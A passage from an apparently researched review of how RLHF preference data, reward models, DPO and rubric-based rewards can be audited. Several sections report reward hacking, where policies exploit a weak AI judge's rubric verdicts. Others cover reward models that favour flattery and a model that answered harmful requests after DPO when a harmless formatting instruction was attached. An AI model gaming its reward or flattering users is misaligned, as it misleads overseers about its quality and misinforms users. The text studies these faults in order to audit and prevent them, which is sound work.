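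The researchers tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose, and the restricted model competed with a model limited to the same number of random directions. The other two groups also saw three inferred reasons after each choice. People in one could keep or delete each reason, and people in the other could regrade it on a five-step scale. The table gives the change in accuracy on choices held out from the model, in percentage points:

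| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding kept or deleted reasons | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding regraded reasons | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show gains over a model that already uses the named dimensions. All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is when the largest number of wrong explanations still fit those choices.

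When people deleted wrong reasons about films, the model didn't get any better at predicting their choices. Yet they clearly preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one, by a wider margin than people in either dilemma group. So people's approval of an explanation is poor evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about the reasons annotators state. It applies research on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the option they rejected. Annotators who compared model responses didn't detect such swaps either. If people can accept the wrong response as their own choice, they probably make up some of their written reasons after choosing.

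Annotators' written reasons can still help an auditor. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues' method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. An auditor can use a written reason as a lead and check whether it predicts the same person's other choices.

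*From Weights to Words* doesn't show that its method works for RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness and depth, but these captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. They didn't test the chatbot dimensions with people.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

Every method so far assumes that annotators have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often they don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and the paper calls these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and sometimes they misread the task. RLHF assumes that annotators are giving a fourth kind of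 answer, one that reflects a real and fairly stable preference.

Their most vivid evidence comes from PRISM, where some annotators scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 exact repeats with scores at least 15 points apart and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The non-attitudes are therefore 57% of these inconsistent cases, not 57% of all annotations. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anybody could have a preference about the content.

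The wording of a prompt can also affect its ratings. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators probably reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 11.3% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% in the paper's headline claim. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure probably adds the results of these two opposite filters, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

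The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It is based on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, relative to chance. But the prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful, so the measure can count sensible distinctions as inconsistency. Someone who rates a mild question about child safety at 20 and a request for abuse at 95 looks less consistent than someone who rates everything on the subject at 90. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13 points higher on average.

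These data are ratings, mostly of prompts. Direct evidence about preference pairs is scarce, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they picked the same response 68% of the time. If each person favours one response in a pair and picks it with a fixed probability, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80%. People repeated 74% of the choices they had marked as strong and 59% of those they had marked as slight, but with only 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The pairs also tested how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, which is probably more a matter of taste than most comparisons.

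### How serious is the challenge?

When people have no real preference (a "non-attitude") and choose at random, their labels shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them, so the usual reply that noise averages out works well. It works much less well when choices depend on wording or on which response comes first, because those effects push many labels the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could represent such patterns. They argue that developers still need to know which kind of noise they have, because they should discard random labels but rewrite questions whose wording affects the choice.

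Another reply is that disagreement carries information. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which collected the harm ratings, found that people with more experience of online abuse rated prompts as more harmful, while annotators who were male, liberal or more educated rated them as less harmful. Such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits, but these differences would be hard to explain if the ratings were random.

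The two papers are compatible. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's traits barely predict how inconsistent they are, while Li and colleagues found that traits do predict how strict they are. People can disagree for real reasons and also each be somewhat unreliable. To separate real disagreement from unreliability, a developer needs several people's judgements of the same pair and repeated judgements from the same person. Ordinary datasets rarely include repeated judgements.

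Repeats are cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which wouldn't suit a project like HelpSteer3, where the average annotator made barely more judgements than that in total. Even 20 repeats would measure one person's consistency only to within about 20 percentage points. A few repeats from each of several hundred people would measure the whole pool's consistency precisely and show which kinds of prompt produce unstable answers.

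Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably stable, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model. Their case is strongest for contested judgements about harm, politics or tone, where an auditor shouldn't assume that a single label reflects someone's values.

### Who can inspect the data?

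Most of these audits used Anthropic's comparisons, Chatbot Arena, PRISM or a few other public datasets, because the data behind leading commercial models are private and even open models don't come with fully documented human comparisons. Lambert writes that paid professionals now produce the data for the most popular models, which raises questions about who they are and how their working conditions affect their choices. Labeling instructions can be informative on their own, and OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, but an auditor also needs the labelers' choices to check how well they match the instructions.

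Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing preference data, though it is also a convenient excuse for withholding it. Customers typed most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, and people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. The fields that make an audit possible also make annotators easier to identify. PluriHarms covers ten demographic traits for each of its 100 annotators. Five age bands, two genders, five levels of education and five political positions already give 250 combinations, so many people in a group of 100 would have a combination that nobody else shared.

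An auditor rarely needs names, though. To measure consistency or find a subgroup with different tastes, an auditor only needs to know which judgements came from the same person. A developer can replace names with random codes, store the key linking codes to names separately, and let outside auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the data.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on their training data, including its type and origin and how they obtained, selected and cleaned it. The documentation must also state what the model is designed to optimise for. The Act doesn't mention preference pairs specifically, but they are training data. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a more specific form, on which providers describe how they annotated their data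 and list the models they used to generate synthetic data.

Providers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and the public doesn't see it. They must also publish a summary of their training content, but it only has to cover broad categories and main sources. Providers of free, open-source models need to publish only the summary, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A provider could meet these duties by describing its comparisons in general terms, without keeping the guideline version, the annotator's reason or the original label for any of them. In the deposit example, the provider might report that an automatic filter corrected some labels, but a regulator couldn't tell from this that the filter had replaced a careful answer with a flattering one.

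## What can be learned by inspecting the reward model, and does it explain the final policy?

An auditor who has the reward model doesn't need to rely on the provider's description of its filters. The auditor can score the two answers about the deposit, and if the flattering one scores 2 points higher, training rewarded flattery. The auditor can also write new responses and score them, which extends the audit beyond the responses that somebody compared in the preference pairs.

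The reward model also exists before the policy it will train, so developers can fix a fault at that stage with some new comparisons and a refit. Fixing it later also takes another run of reinforcement learning. Because developers refit the reward model each round, an auditor can score the same few thousand pairs with every saved version and find the round in which, for example, apologies began to score well. The auditor has to compare the difference in score between the two responses in each pair, because each version has its own zero point.

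### A paired test

The simplest test changes one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the two responses are "It fell on 9 November 1989." and "Great question! It fell on 9 November 1989." If the reward model scores them 3.1 and 3.5, the 0.4 gap means it predicts that annotators would choose the flattering version about 60% of the time.

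One pair is weak evidence, because the gap varies from prompt to prompt. With 200 prompts, an average gap of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 0.07, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The flattering version is also two words longer, so the auditor should also test a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here goes." If the neutral opening alone adds 0.3, most of the 0.4 gap is not due to flattery.

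A gap of 0.4 looks small, but its effect on the policy may not be. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a flattering opening by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. If the gap is the same for every response, this gives:

| Flattering openings before training | KL weight $\beta$ | Flattering openings after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 75% |
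| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 3% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real training doesn't reach the exact solution. Still, the same reward model can lead to a policy that rarely flatters or one that usually does, and an auditor with only the reward model can't tell which will result.

### Shortcut features

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* uses "shortcut" to mean a feature that predicts annotators' choices in the training data but isn't what they wanted. Length and an agreeable tone are familiar examples. Others are harder to spot, such as a topic word like "food" that the reward model associates with positive sentiment.

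It is hard to change one feature of a long response by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features including length, structure and jargon. GPT-4o wrote a baseline response, rewrote it, and then rewrote the rewrite. GPT-4o may change more than the intended feature, and comparing the two rewrites with each other removes some of those side effects. The researchers also used such pairs to fine-tune four reward models, with 750 to 1,000 pairs for each feature.

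These tests need a list of suspected shortcuts, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to produce one. The method proposes reasons for the score gap in each pair, checks them with altered responses and merges the ones that pass. From 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, it produced six suspected shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models against the suspected shortcuts improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and a shortcut that matters in 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of not appearing in it.

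Developers can also discourage shortcuts while fitting the reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors* adds a penalty based on the squared correlation between the scores and each listed feature, and reports better accuracy on unfamiliar data. But a strong enough penalty on length would also stop longer answers from earning credit for extra information.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant they didn't have to choose which responses to test. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench.

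A small Gemma-based reward model scored "LOVE" at 4.6 and "Hitler" and several slurs at around −9.5, as one might hope. But it also scored "blacks" near the bottom, at −9.25, the same score as "pathologist".

One-word answers are unlike the responses these models trained on, so some strange scores are to be expected. The researchers therefore took a human baseline from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. On average, the reward models agreed with the website's users on how to order two of these things about 64% of the time, and with each other about 78% of the time (converting the paper's rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55). Users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 entries, while the models ranked the entry about 6,600th on average.

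The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If mentions of a group appear mostly in hateful text that annotators reject, the reward model may learn to penalise the mention itself. A policy trained on those scores could then tend to avoid any discussion of the group. The website's users aren't a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than 6,000 places.

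The reward models also agreed less with users about the things users ranked lowest. They ordered pairs from the 100 highest-ranked things as users did about 60% of the time, compared with 54% for pairs from the 100 lowest-ranked. The researchers think this may be partly because annotators are asked to pick the better response and never the worse one. The weaker agreement is a concern for safety, where telling bad answers apart matters most.

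Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the best thing ever, this was true in all ten models. But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for this, the effect was significant in only two models for that question, compared with eight for the question about the worst thing ever.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model and seems to keep some of that model's preferences. This would contradict one of several presumptions that *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) identifies behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, namely that the reward model's only preferences come from the data collected for it.

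In the one-word test, a Gemma-based reward model ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up by testing 54 versions of the question and using psychologists' word lists to count answers related to agency, which covers individual achievement (success, skill, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based reward models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

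The language models already differed in the same way before any reward modelling, in the probabilities they gave to these words. To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off and never closed. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

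This is probably because very few comparisons bear on whether freedom matters more than love. The loss then hardly constrains those scores, so they still mostly reflect the base model. If so, more data would help only by covering such questions, and collecting it for every value a model might have picked up would take a huge amount of work.

A reward model that favours independence over family may have got that leaning from its base model, not from the annotators. An auditor can check this by training a second reward model on the same comparisons, starting from a different base model. If only one of the two reward models has the leaning, it probably came from that model's base.

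Comparing the reward model with the policy is a weaker check than it seems, because the two are often built on the same base model. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning works best when both come from the same line of models. Such models will tend to share biases, and their agreement doesn't show where those biases came from.

### From a score back to preference pairs

Once a test has found a fault, the auditor will want to know which comparisons caused it. The most direct way would be to remove each pair in turn and train again, which is hopeless with 100,000 pairs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a pair $d$,

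$$\mathcal{I}(d)=-\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that pair, $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the fitted model. A positive value means giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. To find pairs that made the reward model favour length, an auditor would use a trusted set in which the concise response is better.

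The matrix $H$ makes this computationally demanding. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained 42 million parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, so $H$ has about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They approximated its inverse and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, this cuts storage from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients took 11 hours at that scale, but the influence calculation then took only 92 seconds, so an auditor can try many trusted sets.

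They tested the method by altering some labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. Given one altered pair and one unaltered pair, the estimates identified the altered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the comparisons came from HelpSteer2, the figure for length fell to 62%.

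The researchers also ran the search on the original labels. People checked the 100 pairs that looked most harmful and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The rate for random pairs is close to the 14.9% that a language model marked as faulty in the contradiction search described earlier, which suggests that the model didn't mark too many. But with only 100 random pairs, the true rate could be from about 7% to 21%, and some of the labels judged wrong may reflect honest differences of opinion.

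Researchers disagree about whether influence estimates can be trusted more generally. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found its approximations competitive with methods that need much more computation. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating $H^{-1}$, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters needn't change a model's behaviour in a corresponding way.

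The task in Min and colleagues' experiments is easier than most because it only requires ranking pairs roughly by how much they worsen one metric. An auditor can reasonably use the estimates to decide which pairs to read first, but they are weak evidence that a particular pair caused a particular fault.

### From behaviour back to preference pairs

An auditor may instead start with something the policy does and trace it back to the data. The best example comes from OLMo 2, an open model. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the preference pairs and the intermediate models along with the final one. The preference training used DPO on 378,341 pairs, with responses that twenty language models wrote and GPT-4o graded.

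In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) looked for changes in behaviour after DPO without starting from a suspected fault. For each of several hundred prompts from real users, they ran the responses from before and after DPO through the earlier model and took the difference between their average internal activations. They did the same with the chosen and rejected responses in a sample of training pairs. If a training pair's difference points in a similar direction to a prompt's, training on that pair would push the model towards the change seen on that prompt. Grouping similar prompts and pairs revealed bolder formatting, longer replies to greetings, and a group of harmful requests that the model refused before DPO but answered afterwards.

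Many of these requests had a harmless formatting instruction attached. The model refused to write something cruel to say to one's parents, but sometimes complied if the request ended with "no more than 50 words". Across 120 such prompts, it gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time. The matching training pairs had a compliant response marked as chosen and a refusal as rejected. GPT-4o had presumably rewarded the compliant responses for following the instructions.

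To test whether these pairs were the cause, the researchers changed the most suspicious ones and repeated the whole of DPO. The table shows the rate of harmful responses afterwards:

| Change to the training pairs | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove random pairs | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Remove pairs ranked highest by activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Remove pairs ranked highest by an AI judge of toxicity | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
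| Reverse random pairs | 7.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Reverse pairs ranked highest by activations | 6.4% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

The behaviour became rarer when the pairs changed, which is much stronger evidence than an influence estimate. But reversing 30,000 random pairs also cut the harmful responses by about a third, so part of the fall from 7.6% to 1.7% didn't depend on finding the right pairs. For an auditor who wants a short list of bad examples, asking a language model which chosen responses were toxic worked better, but it cost $500, compared with about $30 for ranking all the pairs by activations. Neither figure includes retraining.

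The dataset also recorded which model wrote each response, so the researchers could remove every pair whose chosen response came from one of four overrepresented models. Doing so cut the rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on how they ranked the pairs.

### Does the reward model explain the policy?

That investigation involved no separate reward model, which counts against the claim that auditors need one. Knowing what a reward model scores highly also isn't enough to explain why the policy behaves as it does.

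The reward model is a neural network with billions of parameters, and it outputs a score without an explanation. A paired test measures the effect of one feature only in the contexts tested. Adding "Great question!" might raise the score by 0.4 on trivia and by 1.5 when the user shares a poem, but lower it by 0.3 on a medical question. An average over trivia would not show these differences, and nobody can test every combination of feature and context.

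The policy may also learn a different rule from the one in the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores agreement highly when the user is right and poorly when the user is wrong. If users are right in nearly all the training prompts, a policy that always agrees will get almost as much reward as one that checks first. If that policy later agrees with a user's false belief about a drug, the reward model will give the response a low score, and an auditor who sees the score may wrongly conclude that preference training didn't cause the error.

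Some of a policy's behaviour doesn't come from the reward model's score. In the CharacterFlywheel project, emoji use rose even when emojis were hidden from the reward model. Some text that the reward model scores highly also never reaches users. Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens, and many of the results were ungrammatical and full of emojis. The KL penalty makes a policy very unlikely to write such answers. When they tried their one-word test, which asks for the greatest thing ever, on fine-tuned language models, the most probable answers included "The" and "A", which look more like the first words of ordinary sentences than answers to the question.

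Repeated rounds of training make the final policy even harder to explain. For example, the reward model in round 2 might give apologies an extra 0.5 points, which the developer fixes in round 3. If round 3 continues from the round-2 policy, the policy starts out apologetic, the new reward model is neutral about apologies, and the KL penalty discourages any change. The final policy then apologises too much, but the final reward model doesn't explain why, so an auditor would need the one from round 2. Even a complete archive of reward models might not be enough for a model like Llama 2, whose later versions were trained on the best samples from several earlier ones.

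To find out whether a reward model caused a behaviour, developers need to correct the reward model, train the policy again from the same starting point, and check whether the behaviour goes away. Xiao and Aranguri did the equivalent for DPO. Each attempt is expensive with a large policy, so developers will probably reserve this test for serious faults.

### Rewards with written criteria

A rubric avoids one of these problems because people can read it. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, and an AI judge decides which of them a response meets. With a weight $w_k$ for each criterion and $s_k$ equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

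$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For a question about a child's fever, the rubric might give 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for recommending fluids and 2 for warning against aspirin. A response that does only the first two scores 0.8. It would score the same if it also claimed that antibiotics cure viruses, because no criterion covers that claim. An auditor can find this gap by reading the rubric before anyone trains a model.

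The judge is harder to inspect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. With the weak judge on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

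Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Others included giving credit for something the response only implied, or for being roughly on topic.

Using a better judge solved only part of the problem. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to content a response should include, and under 9% went to things it should avoid or get right.

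All of these verdicts come from language models, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The trained policy's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, kept rising, so doctors might not agree that the answers got worse. But HealthBench gives most of its weight to what a response contains, so it may miss the same problems. Asking doctors to compare the two sets of answers without a rubric would help settle whether the answers got worse.

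Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write ten responses, and compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, and when it stops shrinking, the real gains have probably stopped too. In all four main training runs, this measure followed the checking models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. The training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

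Some work tries to prevent reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to test whether an automated auditor can tell from the training logs when the policy begins to exploit one.

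### Which method is easiest to audit?

| Method | What an auditor can inspect before training | What remains hard to know |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | The pairs, and the score of any response | Why a response gets its score, and what the policy will learn from it |
| DPO | The pairs | What the policy will learn from the pairs |
| Rubric with an AI judge | The criteria, their weights, and the judge's verdict on any response | How the judge will treat responses written to please it, and what the criteria leave out |

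The best argument for a separate reward model is that developers can test it early. A paired test for flattery takes minutes, and including one in a release process might have caught a problem that users discovered instead. The argument against is that a clean result may give developers false confidence, because the test covers only the problems someone thought of and the policy can still go wrong in other ways.

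DPO has fewer moving parts. No reward model adds its own errors or inherited values between the pairs and the policy, which probably makes it easier to trace behaviour back to the data. It isn't free of inherited values, though, because the policy has a base model too. The implied score that an auditor can compute after DPO also has a practical flaw. The log ratio of a token's probability after training, $q$, to its probability before, $p$, gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weight it by the average probability:

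$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

A word whose probability rises from 20% to 40% scores 0.21, while a junk token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero. They tested several such measures on a model they had deliberately made more authoritarian, and this one was best at recovering the words they had boosted. But computing it requires the trained policy, so it can't be used to spot problems before training.

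Rubrics are the easiest of the three to argue about. A doctor with no knowledge of machine learning can read one and object that it never penalises false claims. Stored verdicts also let an auditor recheck each criterion with a different judge. But the policy is trained on one judge's reading of the rubric, and because the rubric is readable, people may mistake it for a full account of what the developer rewarded.

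A developer who prefers DPO could still fit a reward model to the same pairs just for the audit. Its scores would show what the pairs appear to reward, and paired tests could catch a preference for flattery before the policy learns it. Neither the scores nor the tests would show what DPO will learn from those pairs, so the trained policy would need the same tests.
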